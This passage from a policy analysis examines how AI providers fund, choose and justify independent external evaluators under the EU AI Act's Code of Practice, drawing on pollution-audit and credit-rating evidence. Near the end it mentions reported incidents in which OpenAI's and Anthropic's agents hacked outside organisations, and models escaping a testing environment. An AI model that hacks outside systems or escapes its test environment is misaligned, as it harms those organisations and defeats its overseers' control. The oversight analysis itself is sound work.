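The hypothetical evaluator spends about EUR 240,000 a year per employee, or EUR 1,090 per working day. Six people working for 20 days therefore cost about EUR 131,000. Preparing the questions and writing the report might take as long again, bringing the total to EUR 262,000, and paying human experts for comparison scores might raise it to about EUR 300,000. These figures exclude computing, which the provider supplies. If ten providers each released two models a year and each model needed outside tests for four risks, the 80 evaluations would cost EUR 24 million. Adding a quarter for repeat tests and administration gives a rough total of EUR 30 million a year.

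If ten providers split the estimated cost of EUR 30 million equally, each would pay EUR 3 million, which is 1.5% of revenue for a small developer that earns EUR 200 million. If the ten together earned EUR 100 billion, a levy on revenue would need a rate of only 0.03%, and the small developer would pay EUR 60,000. Its own eight evaluations would cost EUR 2.4 million, so the large companies would pay for most of its testing. They may object, although the public has the same interest in testing a dangerous model whoever makes it. The cost estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three, but the rate would still be below 0.1%.

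The EU already charges very large online platforms a yearly fee for their supervision under the Digital Services Act, capped at 0.05% of worldwide net income. A similar cap would exempt any AI developer that makes a loss, so revenue is the better basis for an AI levy. A levy can also be challenged successfully in court. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out the calculation method in the wrong type of legal act.

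Regulators can also order a test and make the provider pay for it. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require an independent "skilled person" to review a firm. Either the authority or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays either way. This arrangement needs no standing fund and would suit a second test when the first left doubts.

### Insurers, taxpayers and donors

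Insurers have long been involved in safety testing. Koivula and Tlaie trace Germany's TÜV inspection bodies to a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it wants an accurate test. But if a policy pays at most EUR 500 million, the insurer has no financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost EUR 1 billion or EUR 100 billion, and systemic risks are at the upper end of that range. Koivula and Tlaie accept that such risks are harder to insure than car accidents. They expect that insurers would mainly offer lower premiums to companies that undergo credible assessments, and think this would require strong liability laws. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks from their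 policies.

An evaluator funded from a public budget needs no money from the provider, and public funding suits tests that need classified knowledge. But taxpayers then pay for something the companies could easily afford, and a new government can cut the budget.

Philanthropy has funded much of the field so far, though in 2025 Koivula and Tlaie called this funding unpredictable and insufficient. METR's recent fundraising suggests that money is no longer the main constraint for the most prominent evaluators, but donors still choose which causes to fund. If they worry mostly about loss of control, an excellent team that tests for harmful manipulation may go unfunded.

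A provider that needs an evaluator this year can realistically either pay one directly or use one that donors or a government already support. A levy on revenue looks like the best long-term arrangement, because it keeps the polluter-pays principle without letting a provider reward or punish an individual evaluator. Until a levy exists, a direct fee seems acceptable if it is fixed, covers a minimum amount of work, is paid whatever the result, and is disclosed from the start.

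### The hypothetical evaluator's fees

The provider's EUR 1.2 million pays for four evaluations a year at EUR 300,000 each, including the biological test. If the provider left, the evaluator's savings of EUR 1.5 million could replace those fees for 15 months, and most of its grants run for two more years. It would survive without dismissing anyone in the first year. The provider's 20% share of its income is above both auditing thresholds, but under the EU rule even three years at that level would first lead to disclosure and a discussion of safeguards, not an immediate ban.

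The provider can therefore defend treating the evaluator as financially independent this year. That would be harder to defend if the share stayed at 20%, because the evaluator would start to plan its staffing around the money. Giving up one of the four evaluations next year would lower the share only to 16%, so the evaluator agrees to give up two, which lowers it to 11%.

They also change the contract. The draft made the second half of the fee due when the provider "approves" the report. The new version makes it due on delivery and requires the provider to pay the full fee if it cancels the test after seeing early results. It also allows the evaluator to publish the size of the fee. With these terms and the earlier changes to the team and the conflict of interest policy, the evaluator meets the Code's definition of an independent external evaluator.

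## Choosing the evaluator, and whether the provider should choose

A fee fixed in advance protects an evaluator during one test, but the provider can still hire someone else for the next. The Code (Samwald et al.) leaves the choice of evaluator to the provider. It requires Signatories to "ensure" that qualified, independent outsiders test the model, but says little about how to find them.

### How a provider searches

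Those few words are part of the exemption for failed searches, so they are strictly conditions for going without an evaluator. A provider that already knows a suitable one can appoint it tomorrow without advertising. A provider that might need the exemption should be able to show that it followed these steps:

1. It searched early. The Code's example is a public call open for 20 business days.
2. It promptly notified the evaluators it had identified. The Code doesn't say what the notice should contain, but evaluators need to know the risk, the dates and the kind of access in order to keep staff free.
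3. It checked each candidate against the three qualification conditions and the definition of independence.
4. It appointed a candidate that passed, or found that none did.

The Code does not define "early", so the provider has to count back from the launch. The call takes four weeks, and checking the candidates perhaps two. The contract, background checks and new test questions might take three more, the evaluation four and the report two, for a total of 15 weeks. If a provider opens its call six weeks before launch, no candidate could finish in time, however well qualified.

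For testing after market placement, the provider must publish "suitable criteria for assessing applications". Appendix 3.5 imposes no such duty, presumably because its three conditions are already public. But the outcome depends on how the provider reads them, for example on whether it thinks "appropriate" security means an ISO certificate. Applicants under Appendix 3.5, which covers the more demanding kind of testing, may therefore have to guess what standard they must meet. A provider can fix this by publishing its reading with the call. Neither provision gives rejected candidates a right to reasons or an appeal.

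The provider does not have to choose the evaluator itself. The word "ensure" does not specify who chooses, so a Signatory could ask a university or an association of evaluators to pick from the candidates that meet the conditions.

### The argument against provider selection

The case against letting providers choose has four premises:

1. The provider chooses its evaluator.
2. The evaluator wants more work from the provider, or more access to its models.
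3. The evaluator's findings affect whether it gets them.
4. Outsiders cannot easily tell a thorough evaluation from a lenient one.

If all four are true, an evaluator gains by being lenient and risks little. It can do this without lying, for example by ending its attempts to elicit a capability a few days early, or by writing "limited evidence of uplift" where a stricter colleague would have written "some evidence".

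Only a few organisations can test a leading model for a given risk, so a provider that dislikes all of them can't easily find another. But Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. A provider can therefore keep a demanding evaluator while narrowing what it is asked to assess.

Nearly every evaluator wants to work with the provider again. Even METR, which refuses providers' money, can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. Adan and colleagues cite earlier research on how this dependence implicitly pressures evaluators to avoid findings that might endanger their access. They call an evaluator independent only if it can choose what to test, publish without restriction, keep testing across model releases, and attack a system without risking its access. This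 standard is stricter than the Code's, and no evaluator that a provider has invited under Appendix 3.5 fully meets it.

The public record gives the least support to the premise that evaluators who report unwelcome findings are not invited back. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities during its March 2026 visit to Anthropic, and that Anthropic's chief executive later committed the company to an ongoing arrangement for embedded evaluators. In late August METR published a detailed report on the hacking incident at OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, for a first phase of embedded assessments.

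These cases show that a provider can tolerate bad news, at least from a famous evaluator while the public is watching. They are weak evidence about small firms, because neither side would normally announce that a small firm's contract had lapsed. Providers can also renew a relationship on narrower terms. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of a pledge by its chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI says the agreements fulfill a separate commitment. There is no evidence that METR's findings led to the narrower access, but an outsider would have trouble finding such evidence even if it existed.

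Signatories promise not to retaliate against evaluators after market placement, which offers some protection. Cancelling an evaluator's account over a critical report would break that promise, but leaving the evaluator out of testing for the next model probably would not. Appendix 3.5 contains no equivalent promise.

Outsiders find it hard to judge the quality of an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. Once a model is on the market, others can test the public version, as Epoch AI did with o3. But that takes months, and the public version usually refuses to answer the questions that matter most for biological risk.

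The incentive therefore exists, but it is unknown how often it changes a result. Pollution auditing and credit rating have better data because researchers could compare assessors' reports with an independent measure.

### The Gujarat trial

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must have a yearly environmental audit, and they used to choose and pay the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's regulator on all 473 factories that were subject to these audits in two industrial regions. They assigned about half at random to a new system with four parts:

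- The researchers drew each factory's auditor by lot, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these back-checks more closely earned more, up to 52,500 rupees, while the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

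Audit reports under the old system were very unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors probably never took the measurements. Auditors reported that 93% of factories in the comparison group met the legal limit for airborne particles, but back-checks found that only 41% did. The auditors' readings also clustered just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

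Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly where a lottery had assigned them, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting better auditors. The factories then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with nearly all of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the extra cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300.

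Nobody knows how much of this improvement came from random assignment, because the trial introduced all the changes together and the sample was too small to test them separately. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. Recently back-checked auditors also became more accurate at factories outside the new system, though Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. Higher pay alone can't explain the improvement, since audit firms that worked under both systems had the extra income whichever system they were auditing under.

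The parts probably work only in combination. If factories had kept the right to choose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still have found customers. With a lottery but no back-checks, a factory could have bribed whichever auditor it drew.

The old system already had a rotation rule that barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off dishonest auditors. Neither measure prevented the false reports, because an auditor who left one factory still needed a reputation for leniency to be hired by the next.

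### Credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Until the 1970s, investors paid for the ratings. Moody's then began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before S&P switched, when only Moody's charged issuers, and afterward.

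When investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers instead, its ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, because it could expect higher fees or because the bond was of poorer quality. That pattern is hard to explain by a general change in S&P's methods.

The higher ratings that Jiang and colleagues found could partly reflect better knowledge. In *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, Bonsall (2014) studied both agencies' switches to charging issuers, using agencies that investors still paid over the same period as a comparison. Relative to those agencies, the ones that switched became better at predicting defaults and predicted them sooner. Bonsall attributes this to the additional private information an agency gets through a contract with the issuer.

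Both studies are about who pays, so they can't show what would have happened if someone else had chosen the agency. Duflo and colleagues cite a more direct comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

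Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, but a provider might have only four or five candidates for evaluating biological risk. A lottery can still work with so few, because an evaluator's findings don't change its chance of future work, whatever the size of the pool. But a small pool makes a poor match more likely. The lottery might pick a team that specializes in viruses for a model whose main danger is toxins, or a team that is unavailable for months.

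Back-checks may suit AI models better than factories. A chimney's emissions change from day to day, so two honest readings ten days apart can differ. But a provider can keep the exact model version the evaluator tested, so a second team can rerun a sample of the questions under the same settings. It is harder to check how thoroughly the first team elicited the model's capabilities. Repeating its procedure would reproduce its mistakes, so the second team also needs some days to try its own methods.

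The effect would probably be smaller than in Gujarat, where auditors were selling readings for less than it cost to take them. Nothing suggests that AI evaluators are doing the same. Duflo and colleagues add that in a market with few auditors, each has more reputation to lose, but note that this did not keep reporting reliable in the United States.

Bonsall's result is a reason for caution about remedies that impose an evaluator on a reluctant provider. The Gujarat auditors needed little more than a place to put their instruments, but an AI evaluator needs documents, engineering help and frank answers from staff. A provider can delay all of these without openly refusing.

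Accurate reports also have to reach someone who acts on them. The factories that cut their pollution were those facing the harshest penalties, which the regulator reserved for pollution far above the limit. The AI Office has had comparable powers only since August 2026.

### The incentive in the failed-search exemption

A provider may launch a model without an external evaluator if it finds none qualified. Because the provider also judges who is qualified, it can exempt itself by setting criteria that no available evaluator meets.

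Even a provider acting in good faith can set requirements that no applicant meets. Suppose 12 organisations apply and the provider has three requirements, each of which 60% of applicants meet. If the requirements are unrelated, an applicant has a 22% chance of meeting all three (0.6³), and the chance that nobody does is 0.784¹², or about 5%. If the provider's lawyers and security staff then add one sensible requirement each, which 60% also meet, the chance that nobody qualifies rises to 38%. Applicants who meet one requirement tend to meet others too, which makes it less likely that nobody qualifies, but each new requirement still raises that chance.

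Strict criteria stop providers from choosing unqualified evaluators who are friendly to them, but they also give providers more grounds for rejecting every evaluator. If the AI Office raises its standards faster than evaluators can meet them, there may be fewer external tests.

The duty to count a missing evaluation as added uncertainty is a weak safeguard. A provider can say that the uncertainty changes nothing if its own tests put the model far below its danger threshold, but those are the tests that an external evaluator would have checked. The provider must also justify in its Model Report why it relied on the exemption, and the AI Office may question that justification.

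While the Code was still a draft, Soder and Oueslati (2025) proposed a tighter rule in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a paper for the think tank interface. External assessment would be the default, and a provider would be exempt only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. They argued that a firm duty would give new evaluation organisations enough certainty to enter the market. They also wanted the AI Office to run an accreditation scheme, so that providers would know which assessors they could trust with their secrets.

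Four weeks is 20 business days, as long as the public call the Code gives as an example. But the final text has no accreditation scheme, which would have made it much harder for a provider to reject every evaluator by its own standard. Without one, a time limit could even make the exemption easier to get, because good evaluators are often busy and a provider could open its call when none of them is free.

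The Code excuses a provider that fails to appoint an evaluator *despite* its search, and the word "despite" somewhat limits the exemption. If a provider finds four candidates and rejects them all for lacking a certificate that the test does not require, its search succeeded, and it failed to appoint anyone because of its own requirement. On this reading, the exemption covers a shortage of evaluators but not excessive requirements. That interpretation is consistent with the Code's instruction to read it in light of its purpose.

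A provider acting in good faith can publish its requirements before the call opens, so that it can't add more after seeing the applicants. It can tell a candidate that nearly qualifies what is missing and allow time to fix it. If there is still no qualified candidate, it can let the best one test the model anyway. That would not satisfy Appendix 3.5, but a flawed external test is usually more informative than none, as long as it is clearly labelled.

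### OpenAI's dismissals and contact with METR

An evaluator also relies on the provider's staff, who know how the systems work and where to look for problems. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had been involved in the investigation of the summer's hacking incident, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact for it.

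OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say what the researchers had shared or with whom.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI cited how he had communicated with METR, without giving details, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had kept to the working norms of the time. They worried that former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns and to work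 with outside organisations as they had before.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published the policy or the messages. A company may discipline an employee who gives an evaluator secrets the two sides had not agreed to share, and a good evaluator would not want them. If Korbak's account is accurate, though, an employee lost a job over conversations the company had assigned. Either way, colleagues who don't know what they are allowed to share will probably say less to the next evaluator.

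OpenAI signed its new agreement with METR about five weeks after the dispute became public. Someone who looked only at whether the company rehired its evaluator would have seen no problem.

The Code does little about this. One of its examples of a healthy risk culture is not retaliating against people who give information about systemic risks to "competent authorities", but METR is not an authority, and the list of examples is only indicative. The contract between provider and evaluator can do more. It can name the staff whom the evaluator may question, list the kinds of information they may share, and state that the provider will not discipline anyone for an honest answer within those limits. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a company give embedded evaluators whatever they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain to them. Under that rule, the company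 decides what to withhold, so individual engineers don't have to.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | Difficulty with few evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment from a list | Findings no longer affect the next job | The draw may produce a poor match |
| Rotation on a fixed schedule | The evaluator leaves on a known date, whatever it finds | The same names soon come round again |
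| Assignment by the AI Office | The provider no longer chooses | The Office must know who is competent and free |
| Several evaluators at once | A lenient result stands out | Each test uses twice the scarce staff |
| Standard contracts | The provider can't shop for weak terms | One evaluator that accepts less undermines the rest |
| Disclosure of evaluators approached and dropped | Outsiders can see a pattern of rejections | Innocent reasons may look suspicious |

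Random assignment has the best evidence behind it, although the Gujarat trial can't isolate its effect. It needs an agreed list of qualified evaluators, which does not yet exist, and either the providers' consent or a new law. It also removes only the evaluator's incentive to please the provider in order to be chosen. An evaluator that sells the provider other services still has a reason to please it, and would have to be excluded from that provider's draw.

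Rotation is less effective than its reputation suggests, as the three-year rule in Gujarat shows. It works better with a fixed term that the provider can't cut short. An evaluator appointed for two years to test every model the provider launches in that time can't lose the second year's work over a finding in the first. It also has time to learn the provider's systems, and Duflo and colleagues think longer assignments may be preferable where such learning takes effort. The evaluator may become too friendly with the provider towards the end of the term, which is a reason to make it non-renewable.

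If the AI Office assigned evaluators, it would build on the Commission's approach to its own evaluations, for which it can keep a standing list of experts. The Office has no stake in a model's commercial success. But it would share the blame if its chosen evaluator missed something, so it might prefer large, established evaluators to better small ones. It would also have to find evaluators as fast as providers release models. In the meantime, it might do better to repeat a sample of the evaluations that providers commission. If providers commission about 80 a year, repeating a random 20% would mean 16 repeats, which would cost perhaps EUR 5 million in total if each were as expensive as the original. The Act lets the Office run its own evaluations only on certain grounds, such as insufficient information, so routine spot checks might need the providers' agreement.

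Using two evaluators for every risk would strain the supply of experts. A second evaluator makes most sense for the risk on which the launch decision depends, or where the provider has a long relationship with its usual evaluator. The two should work separately and deliver their reports on the same day, so that the provider cannot use a mild first report to put pressure on the second evaluator.

Standard contracts make it harder for providers to shop for evaluators with favourable terms. If one evaluator insists on the right to publish and another does not, a provider can choose the second without asking for a lenient result. Brundage and colleagues want standardised terms of engagement for this reason. Charnock and colleagues add that templates save both sides from drafting each agreement from scratch. Evaluators could start standardising terms themselves, because a provider with only five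 candidates can't easily turn down terms that all five share.

Disclosure is the least burdensome remedy and the only one that also addresses the failed-search exemption. The provider would give the AI Office a list of every evaluator it approached, the stage at which each dropped out and the reason. A single rejection proves little, since the evaluator may have been too busy or too expensive. But if three providers each drop the same critical evaluator within a year, or one provider finds nobody qualified for three models in a row, the Office will know to ask why. The list should go only to the Office, because publishing a rejection could unfairly damage a small organisation. The evaluators on it should be able to add their own account.

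A provider can adopt fixed terms, standard contracts and disclosure without waiting for legislation. A lottery among qualified evaluators, with back-checks, looks like the better system once there are enough evaluators to fill a list. Until then, a provider that always uses the same evaluator should expect questions about that choice.

### How the provider found the hypothetical evaluator

The provider opened a public call 16 weeks before launch, and four organisations applied. Two had no biologists. The other two were the hypothetical evaluator and a university group with a strong record.

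The provider's first draft of its criteria required an ISO certificate, an aerosol specialist on the permanent staff and no former employees of the provider. Neither candidate would have met these criteria, so the provider could have claimed the exemption. Its safety team argued that the test required none of them as long as the evaluator lent the subcontractor a secure laptop and kept the provider's former employees out of the sensitive roles. The provider published the revised criteria with the call and gave both candidates ten business days to supply what was missing.

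The university group then found that its staff would be teaching until after the launch, which left only one candidate. The provider could therefore not draw lots and had to appoint an organisation that already earned 20% of its income from the provider. Because of this, the provider committed in the contract to the two evaluations the organisation will carry out next year, with dates and fees, regardless of this year's findings. The provider also sent the AI Office the names of all four applicants and the reasons for each outcome.

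The university group will do the back-check. Once the model is on the market, the group will get free access under Measure 3.5 and rerun a random fifth of the biological questions, with five extra days to try its own elicitation methods. The evaluator knows about the back-check before it starts, but not which questions the group will draw.

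## Justifying the choice to the AI Office

Telling the AI Office about rejected applicants is optional, but every Signatory's Model Report has to account for the evaluators it used. The Office has not observed the search or met the candidates, so a vague explanation can make a sound choice look poor.

### What the Model Report must contain

Samwald and colleagues spread the requirements over three measures of the Code.

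| Measure | What the provider must supply | What makes it useful |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2(3) | How it decided to release the model, and whether and how evaluators' input informed the decision | The finding, and what the provider changed because of it |
| 7.3(1)(g) | The access and other resources it gave evaluators | Model versions, dates, query limits and computing budget |
| 7.4(1) | Any available reports by the evaluators | The full report, or the confidentiality clause that prevents this |
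| 7.4(2) | If it used no evaluator, why it was exempt | The comparison with a safer model, or a record of the failed search |
| 7.4(3) | If it used one, an explanation of the choice "based on the qualification criteria" | Evidence for each condition |

The provider may describe the evaluator's access itself or, when it submits the Model Report, have the evaluator send this information directly to the AI Office. The second option is usually better because the evaluator can add what it requested but did not receive.

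A provider that disputes a finding in an evaluator's report can still attach the report and add a reply, because attaching it does not imply endorsement.

The duty to use outside evaluators applies to each systemic risk, but Measure 7.4(2) requires a justification only if "no independent external evaluator was involved". Read literally, the measure would require no justification from a provider that hired an evaluator for cyberattacks but none for the other three mandatory risks. The exemptions in Appendix 3.5 apply to each risk separately, so the justification should too. A provider can avoid the problem by listing, for each risk, the evaluator it used or its reason for not using one.

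The provider may also explain its choice after the launch. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must cover Measure 7.2 but not 7.4, so for up to three weeks the Office might know that an external evaluation supported the release without knowing why the provider chose that evaluator.

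Providers must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and each update covers the evaluators again. If the share of an evaluator's fees that comes from the provider has risen from 20% to 30% since the last report, the old explanation no longer holds.

### Whether the explanation must cover independence

A provider could answer Measure 7.4(3) by describing the evaluator's virologists, laptops and confidentiality agreement without disclosing that the provider owns a third of the evaluator. Whether that would be enough depends on how one reads the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a different part of the Code, on who inside a provider is responsible for risk. It uses the common methods of legal interpretation, which consider the words' ordinary meaning, context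 and purpose.

The ordinary meaning favours the provider, because independence is not one of the three qualification conditions. On its page about the July workshop, the European Commission itself refers to "qualification and independence criteria", which suggests that the two are separate. The drafters could have used the same wording in Measure 7.4(3).

The context supports the opposite reading. The measure applies only if "at least one independent external evaluator" took part, and under a recital that term has its glossary meaning throughout the chapter. If the only evaluator is not independent of the provider, the provider must instead address Measure 7.4(2) and show that it was exempt. The provider must therefore decide whether the evaluator is independent before it knows which paragraph applies, although the text doesn't expressly require it to explain that decision.

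The purpose of the report is also a reason to include facts about independence. One of the Code's stated objectives is to let the AI Office assess compliance, and without these facts the Office cannot tell whether the provider answered the right paragraph. The EU law principle of *effet utile* also favours the reading that makes a rule work in practice. The best counterargument is that, under the principle of legal certainty, a regulator should not punish a company for leaving out something the text did not clearly require.

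An explanation that omits independence probably satisfies the wording of Measure 7.4(3), but the provider is then claiming independence without showing it. The provider needs evidence of independence anyway, because Measure 10.1 requires it to keep track of key decisions in its risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request.

The Office could settle the matter, since the Code is to be read in accordance with the Office's guidance. On its workshop page, the Office already goes a little further than the glossary, which rules out "dependence", by stating that evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational "influence". A fee of 20% could count as influence without creating dependence. The page is only a summary, but a careful provider would explain what stopped the fee from affecting the result.

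### How the AI Office can check

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission request documents and information from providers. To check a provider's choice of evaluator, it could ask for the contract, the declarations of interest and the evaluator's accounts. Some of these documents belong to the evaluator, so the contract should allow the provider to pass them on.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this, after the Office consults the AI Board, either to assess compliance when information requests have not been enough or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. Under the Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026, the Office can request as much access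 as the provider's own employees have and order the provider to switch off logging.

An evaluation by the Commission's experts can also expose a poor external evaluator. If the external evaluator reported a score of 40% on a set of biology questions and the Commission's experts got 70% from the same version of the model, the Office would have good reason to re-examine how the provider chose the evaluator and how much time and access the provider gave it.

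Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit when turnover exceeds EUR 500 million. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A provider cannot be fined merely for departing from the Code by giving a thin explanation in its Model Report, but it can be fined for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It can also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of misleading information.

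The Office probably can't examine every choice closely. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff. If providers commission about 80 external evaluations a year, each member of the unit would have more than two to examine on top of their other work. Tips from insiders may therefore matter a good deal. Someone at the provider or the evaluator could use the Office's whistleblower tool to report that a stated reason is false.

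### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

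In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission wanted to know, among other things, how much access developers give external evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations. She did not name the companies, and said the request had not gone to every provider because the Commission was already in close contact with some.

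In October Virkkunen again listed "external evaluation" among the subjects of the requests, alongside security and the monitoring of how people use models. Since these subjects match those from August, she may have been describing the same requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, connects the requests with incidents in which the two companies' agents hacked outside organisations. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

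These questions are about how providers treat their evaluators. No reported action up to early December 2026 concerns whether a particular evaluator was qualified or independent. The closest thing to guidance on that is the October report on the July workshop, where participants suggested clarifications to the scoring system and its criteria for financial and management independence.

The Signatory Taskforce has offered no further help so far. Its fourth meeting was on 17 July, before the enforcement powers began. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the meeting covered monitoring models after release, copyright, and clauses that let a provider go further when a competitor releases an unsafe system. The summary mentions no discussion of evaluators.

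### What providers tell the public

The public may never see a provider's explanation of its choice. Measure 10.2 requires a published summary of the Model Report only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary must give a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the mitigations, but need not name an evaluator.

Companies disclose some details of external testing in system cards (the reports they publish with new models) and in replies to surveys. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared these disclosures. Four of the companies it compared have signed the safety chapter.

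| | Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | OpenAI (GPT-5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | xAI (Grok-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators named | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Nine organisations | None | None |
| Payment | No information | No information | Paid for their time; no amounts | No information |
| Conflicts of interest | No information | No information | No information | No information |
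| Longest access before release | No information | Two to three weeks | Three to five weeks | More than five weeks |
| Control over publication | Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction | The same for tests before release; OpenAI has the final say over its system card | Google's staff write the reports | Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction |

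The comparison found no mention of external evaluators for the models of Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba, none of which has signed the Code.

The AI Office could learn little about independence from these disclosures. Google said that it chose organisations for their domain expertise, which covers half of one qualification condition. Google did not name them, so nobody outside the company can look into their funding or former employers. OpenAI's list shows why names matter, because it includes Microsoft's AI Red Team, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. OpenAI could hardly present that team as an independent evaluator without discussing the shareholding, even if the team is excellent at finding flaws.

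The external evaluators in Google's arrangement chose their own methods, but Google's experts then rated how severe the findings were. The glossary requires an independent evaluator to be free from the provider's control "in reaching conclusions", and an evaluator that hands over raw results for the provider to rate may not have reached any conclusions. Such work can still be useful, but under Appendix 3.5 the evaluator should at least assess for itself what the results mean.

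OpenAI's longest period of access, three weeks, also looks short compared with the 20 business days the Code suggests. It may still be enough time overall, because an evaluator can prepare questions before it gets access, but a Model Report should explain the difference.

All four models date from 2025, before the AI Office could enforce the rules. The confidential reports it now receives may contain more information. Public information has since improved in some cases, for example with METR's report on the incident at OpenAI.

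### Signs of a weak explanation

Weak explanations tend to rely on reputation or leave out the awkward facts. A reader at the AI Office, or a provider checking its own draft, can look for these signs:

- The explanation calls the evaluator "leading" or "world-class" but does not say who did the work or what they had tested before.
- It gives one reason for several risks. A good record in cybersecurity cannot justify a choice for biological risk.
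- It describes the evaluator as "mainly grant-funded" without giving the provider's share of its income. Free computing credits are easy to leave out of that figure.
- It offers compliance with AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, as proof of independence. Bak-Coleman argues that the standard is lenient towards family, friends and colleagues, and cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing a current evaluation.
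- It reports that the evaluator's findings "informed" the release but names no finding and no change. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to let evaluators disclose where their conclusions differ from those of company staff, and a report that mentions no disagreement at all deserves a question.
- It repeats the text from the previous model, although the evaluator's team or funding has changed.

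A single sign like these does not prove that the evaluator was unsuitable. A small provider may simply write badly, and the Code allows small and medium-sized companies to give less detail. The AI Office can usually check by asking for the missing fact.

### A model explanation for the hypothetical evaluator

The provider could explain its choice of the hypothetical evaluator for biological risk as follows:

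> Two virologists with doctorates, one of whom spent five years in a high-containment laboratory, wrote the questions with a subcontracted aerosol scientist. An experienced tester from a university led the evaluation. In a trial on an older model, the team scored 52% against a published 71%, found that a length limit was cutting off answers, and then scored 69%. The evaluator has no security certificate, but it used managed laptops, accounts that expired after the test and an encrypted folder for dangerous answers. It never stored the model's weights, and staff who needed them passed background checks and worked on the provider's premises. The evaluator signed an agreement that protects the provider's confidential information but does not cover the evaluator's conclusions or restrict what it may tell the AI Office. The provider pays the evaluator EUR 1.2 million a year, which is 20% of its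 income and will fall to 11% next year. The evaluator could replace this income from savings for 15 months, and most of its grants run for two more years. The fee for this test was EUR 300,000, whatever the result. The provider has no say in the evaluator's management. Two of the evaluator's engineers used to work for the provider. One holds shares in the provider and took no part in the test. The other left the provider eight months ago and ran tests, but did not lead the evaluation, score answers or sign the report. A director of the evaluator can remove anyone with a conflict of interest. The evaluator was one of four organisations that answered a public call. Two of the others had no biologists, and the third had no staff available before the launch.

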